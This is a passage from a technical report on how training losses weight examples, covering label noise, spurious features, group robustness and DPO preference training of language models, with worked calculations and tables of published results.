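| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, AFR fell below the roughly 60 per cent that ordinary training reached on the original labels. Performance also fell on CelebA. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, AFR dropped from 80.9 to 58.8 per cent and Group DRO from 89.3 to 54.8 per cent.

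Group DRO is vulnerable to wrong labels even when the groups are known, and the group sizes may explain why. If the groups are defined using the recorded labels, flipping 10 per cent of the labels moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group for waterbirds on land, where only about 50 correctly labelled examples remain. About seven eighths of that group is then mislabelled, and Group DRO gives the group more weight because its loss is high.

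How much harm wrong labels do also depends on how they arise. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with colour as the spurious feature, and 25 per cent of its labels are wrong by design. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, *Just Train Twice* still raises worst-group accuracy there from 3.4 to 67.3 per cent. In the dataset's original construction, the colour depends on the label after flipping, so wrong labels are equally common whether or not an example's colour agrees with its label. Only a quarter of the examples that a model relying on colour gets wrong are therefore mislabelled. Flipping labels in finished data, as in the Waterbirds test, concentrates the wrong labels among the model's errors.

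Label correction is harder when only the minority groups have wrong labels. When Jo and colleagues raised the proportion of wrong labels in the minority groups of Waterbirds from 10 to 60 per cent, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 to 7.5 per cent. At 60 per cent, most of a minority image's nearest neighbours also have wrong labels, so changing its label to match theirs can make the labels worse. POTER still reached 78.3 per cent.

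POTER weights training examples by comparing them with trusted examples instead of using their loss. The trusted examples are minority pictures with correct labels from a validation set. POTER represents all pictures by the features of a network that has not been trained on the task. Within each recorded class, it uses optimal transport to match the training examples to the trusted ones with the smallest total squared distance between features. This gives each training example a number that is large if the example fits the trusted set badly, and the importance weight falls exponentially with that number.

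A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird is compared with trusted waterbirds on land. The picture gets a low weight because only the background matches, even though its loss would be high. With the original Waterbirds labels, the average importance weight is 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. Given the group sizes, these weights raise the minority share at the start of training from 5 to 36 per cent.

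This robustness depends on a large amount of trusted data. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 minority pictures with known groups, about two and a half times as many as the training set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a carefully labelled set with known groups, which it uses to estimate how each training example affects accuracy on those groups. Its worst-group accuracy falls only slightly when up to 40 per cent of the other labels are wrong, and it recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the trusted set. Neither approach directly helps with a group that nobody thought to include in the trusted set, and Jo and colleagues leave that problem open.

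## Losses that weight examples differently

Most methods that find minority examples through their early losses keep the logistic loss and then copy, resample or reweight those examples. Changing the loss changes the weights directly, because the slope of the loss at an example's margin determines that example's weight. The table gives the weights under the logistic loss and four alternatives.

| Margin m | Logistic | Focal (g = 2) | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Spectral decoupling (λ = 0.1) | Polynomial tail (α = 1) |
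|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.881 | 1.077 | 0.199 | 1.081 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.308 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.109 | -0.081 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | -0.382 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 0.00005 | -1.000 | 0.01 |

Multiplying a whole column by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the ratios within a column matter more than the values.

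All five losses depend only on the margin, so a linear model that starts at zero makes its first updates in the same direction under each. The choice of loss can still change how soon the example weights become unequal and which solution training reaches. The first updates change direction only if the loss or the training data also distinguishes between classes or groups.

### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed their loss for detectors that check up to 100,000 positions in each image, only a few of which contain an object. Most background positions are easy to classify, but there are so many of them that their small losses add up and dominate training. With p as the probability of the correct label, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

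-(1-p)^g log p

Setting g to zero gives the ordinary cross-entropy, and g = 2 worked best in their experiments. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the example weight

(1-p)^g [(1-p) - g p log p]

At p = 0.9 and g = 2, the loss is 100 times smaller than the cross-entropy, but the weight is only about 35 times smaller. The second term in the brackets, which reflects the slope of the added factor, causes this difference. It also raises the weight of badly misclassified examples slightly above one.

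Focal loss starts to act soon after the first updates. A margin of 0.4 lowers the logistic weight by 20 per cent from its starting value and the focal weight by 45 per cent, so the majority stops dominating sooner. The late phase changes less, because the focal weight still decays exponentially at large margins, as approximately 3 exp(-3m) for g = 2. In the four-point dataset with features of equal size, the spurious coefficient settles at 0.49 instead of 1.47, but the core coefficient also grows only a third as fast. The relative reliance on the spurious feature therefore still fades only as 1/ln t.

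Lin and colleagues also made their detector start by giving every position a low probability of containing an object, such as 0.01, because the background could otherwise make early training unstable. With one object per 1,000 background positions, this raises the objects' share of the logistic weight at the first step from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Under focal loss with g = 2, it raises the share to over 99 per cent. The detector, RetinaNet, reached an average precision of 39.1 on the COCO benchmark, higher than any earlier single model. Other losses of a similar shape worked equally well.

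Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, and it is a poor choice for data with wrong labels. If correctly labelled examples have a margin of 2 and mislabelled ones a margin of -2, each mislabelled example has 7 times the weight of a correctly labelled one under the logistic loss and about 220 times under focal loss.

### Generalised cross-entropy

A loss for noisy labels should do the reverse and give little weight to examples that the model finds very unlikely. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, propose

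(1 - p^q)/q

with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 - p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error between the label and the predicted probabilities. The example weight is

p^q (1-p)

The weight peaks at p = q/(1+q). For q = 0.7, this is a probability of 0.41, or a margin of -0.36, and the weight falls again for examples with lower margins.

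The case q = 1 shows why this helps with wrong labels. With two classes, the losses for the two possible labels add up to one. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped at random, an example with loss L under its true label has an expected loss of (1-r)L + r(1-L), which equals (1-2r)L + r. As long as r is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones.

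This robustness slows training. With 100 classes, p starts near 0.01, so the starting weight at q = 1 is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the best test accuracy with the mean absolute error in 2,000 epochs was 38.3 per cent, while the cross-entropy reached 39.9 per cent after seven epochs. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore recommend a value of q between 0 and 1.

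When 20 per cent of labels are wrong, the gradients from clean and mislabelled examples cancel along the core feature at a margin of 1.39 under the logistic loss. Under generalised cross-entropy, they cancel at (ln 4)/(1-q), which is 4.6 for q = 0.7. At that margin, a mislabelled example has a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.8 under the logistic loss, so it does much less to drive memorisation.

The same calculation shows the danger for minority groups. When a 5 per cent minority contradicts a spurious feature, as in the XOR model, the balance margin rises from 2.9 to 9.8, and the model becomes far more confident in the spurious feature. *Learning from Failure* uses this effect to train a deliberately biased network with generalised cross-entropy.

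Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version that gives no weight to examples with p below a threshold, which they set to 0.5. At the start of ten-class training, nearly every example is below that threshold, so they alternate between training the network and updating the list of examples to ignore.

### Losses with a target margin

Focal loss and generalised cross-entropy always push margins upwards. Spectral decoupling, which *Gradient Starvation* proposes, stops this push at a moderate margin. It adds the penalty (λ/2) f(x)² to the logistic loss, and since the squared score equals the squared margin, the example weight becomes

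sigmoid(-m) - λm

For λ = 0.1, the weight is zero at m = 1.63 and negative for larger margins, so training lowers those margins. The first updates hardly change, because λm is small when m is near zero, but the late phase changes completely.

In the four-point dataset with features of equal size and a 95 per cent majority, both groups' margins now approach 1.63. The spurious coefficient, which is half the difference between the margins, peaks at about 0.64 near t = 6 and falls to 0.06 by t = 100. Under the logistic loss, it is still 1.52 at t = 100. As with the squared loss, the minority's margin can catch up with the majority's because the target is fixed.

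Puli and colleagues explain why this favours a perfect core feature. A linear model that uses only that feature gives every example the same margin. Using the spurious feature raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's, so a loss that rewards equal margins discourages it. For their linear dataset, they prove that if there are more examples than input dimensions, any classifier with exactly equal positive margins uses only the core feature. Requiring equal margins gives one equation per example, and with more equations than coefficients, the core-only solution is almost surely the only one. When there are more dimensions than examples, the model can also equalise the margins by fitting noise, so the theorem does not apply.

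They call losses of this kind margin control and test three besides spectral decoupling:

- Sigma-damp applies the logistic loss to m sigmoid(-m/T), where T is a constant. This damped margin peaks at 0.278T, when the actual margin is 1.278T, and training pushes larger margins back.
- Sigma-stitch is the logistic loss up to a margin u. Above u, it replaces m with 2u - m, so the loss rises again.
- Marg-log adds the penalty λ log(1 + f(x)²), which gives the weight sigmoid(-m) - 2λm/(1+m²). The pull back is gentler for large margins than in spectral decoupling.

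The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. In each cell, the first number comes from choosing settings and stopping times using group labels in the validation set, and the second from using only class labels. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
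|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Sigma-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Sigma-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Margin control has the clearest advantage without group labels, where every version beats both ordinary training and *Just Train Twice* on all three datasets. It also needs only one training run. But *Just Train Twice* scored more than 11 points higher on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' comparison than in this one, so the differences between papers are as large as many of the differences between methods.

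In *Gradient Starvation*, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent and lowered average accuracy by three points. The version used on CelebA replaces the method's usual penalty with (λ/2)(f(x) - γ)², where γ is a target score. Each of the two classes has its own λ and γ, so there are four numbers to tune.

On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey images. The settings were chosen using the test data, so the result shows what the method can do under favourable conditions. The network had still learned the colours, because when the test images contained only colour, with the training correlation reversed, its accuracy was 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network's. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit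 could outweigh the colour.

Wrong labels are a risk for spectral decoupling because the weight it gives an example has no upper limit. At a margin of -10 and λ = 0.1, the weight is about 2, twice the maximum under the logistic loss. Even so, the network did not memorise the wrong labels in Colored MNIST, which make up a quarter of the total. Its training accuracy after 1,000 epochs was only 70.0 per cent.

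### Polynomial tails

Under the logistic loss, importance weights lose their effect late in training because the example weight decays exponentially. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one. Above a margin of β, the loss is

1/[m - (β-1)]^α

In the simplest case, α = β = 1, the loss above the threshold is 1/m and the weight is 1/m². Below the threshold, the loss is a rescaled logistic loss, so the early phase changes little. Confidently classified examples, however, keep far more weight than under the logistic loss.

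With a polynomial tail, an importance weight c has a lasting effect because it divides the margin instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it. An example with importance weight c and margin m gets weight c/m², the same as an example with importance weight 1 and margin m/√c, however large m becomes. Wang and colleagues prove that on separable data a linear model approaches the direction that minimises the sum of c/(margin)^α over all examples. This direction depends on the importance weights.

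Their theory also calls for larger importance weights than usual. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the standard choice is c = τ for the smaller class, but their theorem requires c to be about τ³. To see why, suppose the examples are nearly at right angles, so that each example's margin grows only through its own weight. With α = 1, the margin satisfies m' = c/m², up to a constant, so it grows as (3ct)^(1/3), and the example's weight c/m² is proportional to the cube root of c. The smaller class therefore matches the larger one's total weight only if c = τ³. With an exponential tail, the same calculation gives a weight of 1/t for every c.

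Without importance weights, a polynomial tail is harmful because it also preserves the effect of unequal group sizes. In the four-point dataset with features of equal size, the majority margin stays at 19^(1/3), or about 2.7, times the minority margin. The spurious coefficient therefore stays at 45 per cent of the core coefficient, whereas under the logistic loss this proportion slowly falls to zero.

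Wang and colleagues tested the polynomial loss on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on a small subset of CelebA. They trained the networks past perfect training accuracy, without regularisation. With importance weights, the polynomial loss beat the cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Discarding examples from the larger groups and using the ordinary cross-entropy also worked well. When training stopped early, importance weights worked with the cross-entropy too, and the two losses did about equally well on CelebA.

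### Shifting and scaling the margin

A loss can treat classes or groups differently in ways that importance weights cannot. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in the vector-scaling (VS) loss:

c log(1 + exp(ι - Δm))

Here c is an importance weight, ι shifts the margin and Δ scales it. Each class or group has its own three values. The example weight is

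c Δ sigmoid(ι - Δm)

Using only the shift gives the two-class form of logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020. If the rare class makes up a tenth of the data, its shift is ln 9 and the common class's shift is -ln 9. At a margin of zero, each rare example has a weight of 0.9 and each common one a weight of 0.1, so the two classes have equal total weight from the first step. Late in training, an example's weight is close to exp(ι) exp(-m), so the shift acts like an importance weight of exp(ι). It therefore has no effect on the limit when the data are separable.

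With many classes, logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit in the training loss. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) points out that an example of a rare class then gets a larger gradient than an example of a common class with the same logits. In ordinary training, the first step can also lower the scores of rare classes. The adjustment prevents this because the model starts by predicting each class at its actual frequency. A class's coefficients then change by its frequency times the difference between its average input and the overall average, so they barely change when the two averages are similar.

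The scale Δ changes the limit. Late in training, the weight is proportional to exp(-Δm), so the weights stay comparable only if Δm is about equal for the hardest examples of both classes. A class with half the Δ therefore ends up with twice the margin. Kini and colleagues prove that the best linear model of a given length approaches the solution of a cost-sensitive support vector machine, which requires a larger margin for one class than the other. Neither c nor ι affects this solution.

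Giving the minority a larger final margin thus requires a smaller Δ, but a smaller Δ harms early training by reducing the minority's weight when the majority already dominates. When all margins are zero and there is no shift, the weight is cΔ/2, so halving Δ halves the weight. The VS loss uses the shift to offset this reduction.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, choose values that work in both phases. They use the exponential form of the loss and set Δ roughly equal to a group's share of the data, with ι = -2 ln Δ. An example's weight is then exp(-Δm)/Δ. At the start, this weight is inversely proportional to the group's share, so both groups have equal total weight, and later the smaller group gets the larger margin. They prove that with many more dimensions than examples, worst-group error can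 become very small at any degree of imbalance, provided the core features are at least as strong as the spurious ones. Logit adjustment alone can fail on the same kind of data.

The next table gives results from Kini and colleagues. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, class sizes fall gradually, and the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. In the step version, half of the classes have one hundredth as many examples as the other half. The two CIFAR-10 columns show accuracy (%) with all classes counted equally, and the Waterbirds column shows worst-group accuracy (%).

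| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| Importance weights | 72.6 | 67.3 | – |
| Shift only | 80.8 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Scale only | 79.6 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| VS loss | 80.8 | 79.1 | 76.7 |

The Waterbirds networks trained for 300 epochs, and scaling helped much more than shifting, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, shifting does better. In theory it has no effect on the limit, but training a real network stops well before that limit. Kini and colleagues also tuned the values on the same images they used for the reported CIFAR-10 scores, so the VS loss, which includes the other two losses as special cases, was unlikely to score worse than either.

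In an earlier draft of their paper, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) note that logit adjustment can outperform the VS loss when the data are not separable. The VS loss is also sensitive to its settings. On Wang and colleagues' cats and dogs data, it reached 58.6 per cent with values from the published range. A wider search found values that raised this by ten points, to two points above the polynomial loss. These values made the VS loss similar to logit adjustment.

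Logit adjustment is also limited for very rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that it assumes the images within each class have the same distribution in training and at test time. A handful of training images may represent their class badly, and correcting for class frequency can't fix that.

### Logit correction

The group version of the VS loss needs a group label for every training example. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the groups during training. A helper network trained with generalised cross-entropy estimates the spurious feature. The main network trains with the logarithm of the estimated group frequency added to each logit.

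If the helper recognises the backgrounds in Waterbirds correctly, the shift between the two logits for a picture on land is ln(3,498/56), or 4.1. At the start, each waterbird on land therefore has a weight of 0.984 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.016, which gives both groups a total weight of 55. The two groups on water also start with equal total weights. The minority groups therefore begin with 50 per cent of the weight instead of 5 per cent, and the first updates no longer favour the background.

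The helper also starts untrained, so its estimates take time to become useful. Liu and colleagues found that updating the estimated frequencies only once per epoch worked much worse than updating them after every batch. They attribute the difference to misleading corrections early in training, when predictions change fastest.

Logit correction reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, 88.1 on CelebA and 70.3 on CivilComments. Part of the gain comes from a second technique, Group MixUp, which blends each minority picture with a majority picture of the same class to create new examples. Liu and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and together on a dataset of faces, where the task is to tell young from old and gender is the spurious feature. Accuracy on the minority group was 56.9 per cent with ordinary training, 63.2 with Group MixUp, 66.5 with the corrected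 loss and 69.7 with both.

Liu and colleagues also argue that their loss gives minority examples larger margins, and they measure these larger margins in trained networks. But the correction is an additive shift, so the theorem of Kini and colleagues implies that its effect should fade over long training on separable data. Wrong labels are a more immediate problem. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, the helper treats it as a waterbird on land, and the correction raises its weight at the start of training from 0.5 to about 0.98.

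### Balanced data first

Progressive data expansion, a training method from Deng and colleagues, keeps the logistic loss and changes the data used in the first phase. Training starts on a warm-up set in which every group has as many examples as the smallest group. For Waterbirds, this set has 224 pictures in total. Balancing the groups removes the spurious feature's initial advantage, so the network learns the core feature. The method then adds the remaining data a few examples at a time and keeps the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

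Their experiments give these worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the balanced subset alone accounts for most of the gain. The later data add 3 to 5 points, but only if introduced slowly. On Waterbirds, adding 50 pictures at a time instead of 10 lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.3 to 88.1 per cent, and keeping the warm-up's learning rate lowered it to 85.4 per cent. The procedure took the equivalent of about 9 epochs, compared with 92 for Group DRO.

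Deng and colleagues attribute the success of the second stage to momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimisers add to each step. After the warm-up, this average still points towards the core feature. On Waterbirds, performance dropped quickly when they reset it. But in their simulation, resetting it lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0 to 92.5 per cent, while adding all the new data at once lowered it to 74.2 per cent. The example weights are another possible explanation. Once the network relies on the core feature, new majority examples already have positive margins, so they start with low weights and push the network less towards the spurious feature.

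The method requires group labels for the training data and adds several settings to tune, including the length of the warm-up and the size and number of the expansions. Wrong labels in the smallest group can also make the warm-up set unreliable, because that group makes up a large share of the set (a quarter on Waterbirds).

### Combining corrections and simple balancing

Combining two corrections for class imbalance can give lower accuracy than using either alone. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested logit adjustment and resampling that draws all classes equally often on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, with the paper's own data augmentation throughout. Overall accuracy was 45.8 per cent with resampling, 47.2 with logit adjustment and 45.0 with both. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4 per cent, from 18.2 with resampling alone and 26.1 with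 logit adjustment alone. But accuracy on the most common classes fell to 48.7 per cent, from over 62 with either method alone.

Simple balancing is still hard to beat when group labels are available. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained an ordinary network on a tenth of Waterbirds, with equal numbers from each group, and its worst-group accuracy was higher than the published results for logit correction and progressive data expansion, though the training set-ups differ. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, retraining only the last layer on balanced validation data gave 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it gave 88.3 per cent, compared with 91.0 for progressive data expansion. The case for a new loss is therefore strongest when even the validation data have no group labels, as in the tests of margin control, or when the smallest group is too small to train on alone.

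## The same weight in preference training of language models

Developers also use the logistic loss to train language models on comparisons between answers. For each prompt, a person or another model marks one of two answers as preferred. Each pair is one training example.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number called the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the rewards r_1 and r_2 of two answers into the probability that the first one wins:

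exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = sigmoid(r_1 - r_2)

If the first answer is preferred, training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. This equals log(1 + exp(-m)), the logistic loss with the reward difference m = r_1 - r_2 as the margin. The example weight is again sigmoid(-m), which here is the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong preference.

RLHF then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards and penalizes it for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

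### The weight in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs no separate reward model. For any reward r, the best model under the penalty gives an answer a probability P proportional to P_ref exp(r/β), where P_ref is its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(P/P_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

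This is the implicit reward. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the reward difference. With P_1 for the preferred answer and P_2 for the rejected one, the margin is m = βG, where

G = log(P_1/P_1,ref) - log(P_2/P_2,ref)

The gap G measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Since the reference model is frozen, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

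-β sigmoid(-m) [grad log P_1 - grad log P_2]

A descent step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues call the sigmoid factor an importance weight, but in this report's terms it is the example weight, because the loss itself produces it.

Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so G is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, even pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer a far higher probability than the chosen one. The first full-batch step therefore follows β/2 times the average of grad log P_1 - grad log P_2 over all pairs. Cai, Zhu and colleagues obtain the same starting direction in a linear approximation of DPO (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026).

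In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measured the size of the first gradient on a language model with 4 billion parameters. Its size divided by β stayed constant to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of β.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of -40 and the rejected one -35. After some training, the values are -38 and -36. The gap G is then 2 + 1 = 3. The effect on the weight depends on β:

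| β | Margin | Example weight | β times weight | β times weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.043 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.25 |

A larger β makes the first updates larger, but the weights then fall sooner. It raises the weight of pairs with a negative margin, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out for a related loss. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

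At a fixed learning rate, lowering β can either move the model further from its reference or keep it closer. One would expect the first, since β is the strength of the penalty, but the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the second as the rule. In Kruzhilov's experiments with plain stochastic gradient descent, the model moved furthest at an intermediate β of about 0.002 to 0.003. It moved less at 0.01, and it hardly moved at the smallest β because its gradients were tiny.

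### Dropping the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarisation, the resulting model produced meaningless text, such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to lowering the rejected answers' probabilities without constraint.

A constant weight makes the loss linear in G. Training can then keep lowering the loss by making a rejected answer less probable, however well the model already separates the pair. The test is good evidence that the weight needs to shrink for pairs the model has learned, but it doesn't show that wrongly ordered pairs need extra weight. Kruzhilov considers nearly the same loss, the limit of a rescaled DPO as β goes to zero, usable though less regularised, so the outcome probably also depends on how long training runs.

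### How far the weights fall

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tracked the weight while training models with 8 billion parameters. They computed it from the average margin of each batch. The weight started near one half, fell gradually and then levelled off. It fell faster at first when β was larger.

For a run with β = 0.01, the reported average of w(1 - w), where w is the batch weight, was 0.24993 over the first 83 steps and 0.23724 over the rest of the single epoch. These averages correspond to weights of about 0.49 and 0.39. The typical pair thus kept more than three quarters of its initial weight, and the run largely stayed in the phase where all examples count about equally. The weights of individual pairs may have spread out more than the batch averages show. The average length of the gradient tripled, from 30 to 90, even though the weight fell.

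Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, report a run at the other extreme. With β = 0.1, the gap G reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, a margin of 154, at which a pair's own weight is practically zero. They derive that, for a single pair under gradient flow, G grows only as (1/β) ln(β²t), which could not reach 1,540 in 2,000 steps. They attribute the difference to interactions between pairs and to the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients, and they fit an effective β to account for it. The measurements support their prediction that the gap keeps growing, but are weak evidence for the logarithmic rate.

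Qu and colleagues also propose stopping the fall by lowering β whenever the batch margin exceeds a target, such as 0.4. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 19.2 to 22.7 per cent. The best schedule fixed in advance, with the same first and last β, reached 20.3 per cent. Once the adjustment began, the batch weight was about 0.42 instead of 0.39. This is a small change for such a gain, and lowering β also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the weight may not be the main cause.

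### Whether training corrects misranked pairs

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Several widely used preference-trained models did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. They then used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had misranked.

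The weight DPO gives a pair depends on the order of the implicit rewards, while Chen and colleagues measured the order of the probabilities. These orders can differ. In the example above, the implicit rewards are in the right order after training, yet the rejected answer is still about seven times as probable as the preferred one. The result therefore does not show that DPO fails on the pairs it weights most, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) interpret it in *FocalPO*.

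The gap G has to exceed c to reverse a log-probability deficit of c, and by then the weight has fallen to sigmoid(-βc), which is 0.007 for c = 50 and β = 0.1. A badly misranked pair therefore loses nearly all its weight before the model ranks it correctly. The finding shows that DPO gives such pairs no special priority at the start, but not what happens to pairs whose weight rises above one half.

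Correcting more rankings doesn't always improve the model either. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

FocalPO reverses the idea of focal loss. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = sigmoid(m) is the probability of the correct order, so badly misordered pairs count less than under DPO. The weight becomes

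p^γ (1-p) (1 + γ log p)

Liu and colleagues describe this as a bell-shaped curve that peaks near a margin of zero. With their setting of γ = 0.05, however, the formula peaks at about -2.2. A pair with a margin of -2 still has six times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO, so the change is mild.

FocalPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.2 to 54.7 per cent on Llama-3-Instruct and from 20.6 to 22.5 per cent on Mistral-Base. A version that emphasised misordered pairs, as the original focal loss does, did worse than DPO. These results suggest that extra weight on misordered pairs does not help. However, the gains are large for such a small change in the weights, and the learning rates may have differed in the direct comparison with DPO.

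### Length as a spurious feature

The first updates follow the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, whatever it consists of. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) separates the differences into core and spurious features and uses a simplified model in which the margin is linear in both. The equations for two groups in a linear model therefore apply directly. For example, the majority group could be the pairs in which the longer answer is preferred.

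Length is the best-documented case. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO strongly exploits length. Their regulariser improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20 per cent. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the implicit reward correlates strongly with length, and that a correction made answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter than DPO's.

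None of these studies measures how much of the length bias arises while the weights are nearly equal, so its link to early training is an inference. The objective can also amplify a small skew in the preferences. Chen and colleagues derive that a perfectly trained model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one answer over another by (α/(1-α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer only because it is longer, its odds rise by a factor of 58 at β = 0.1. A third possible cause is that long answers can have larger gradients, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

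The correlation can be nearly perfect when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that the preferred answer could be identified from its length in several such datasets, and that formatting such as bold type made the two models' answers easy to tell apart in another. Hardly any pairs then contradict the shortcut, so no minority group gains weight as the model learns the shortcut.

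The average difference can also contain useful information. Cai and colleagues trained models to write code, using correct programs as preferred answers and failed ones as rejected. They then reassigned the failed programs to unrelated prompts, which removed what was specific to each pair but kept the general difference between correct and failed programs. Training with the reassigned programs still produced better models than training with gibberish of the same length.

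One remedy is to add pairs in which the answer with the spurious feature is rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for reward models by rewriting answers. For example, it pads a concise answer with redundant phrases and marks the padded version as rejected. In the linear model, such pairs enlarge the minority group and so reduce the average correlation.

Removing the influence of length altogether can do harm, because some prompts call for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods for reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

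### Wrong labels and other losses

A pair whose label is wrong also starts with a weight of one half, and its weight rises as the model learns the true preference from other pairs. Xu and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the pushes from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of ln((1-ε)/ε), as in classification. In their experiment, the final gap G was 1,041 with clean labels, and 114, 97 and 64 with 5, 10 and 20 per cent flipped. The formula gives 130, 97 and 61 after they divide β by 4.4, a factor fitted to the clean run. The formula treats all pairs alike, so it does not apply to a model that memorises individual wrong labels.

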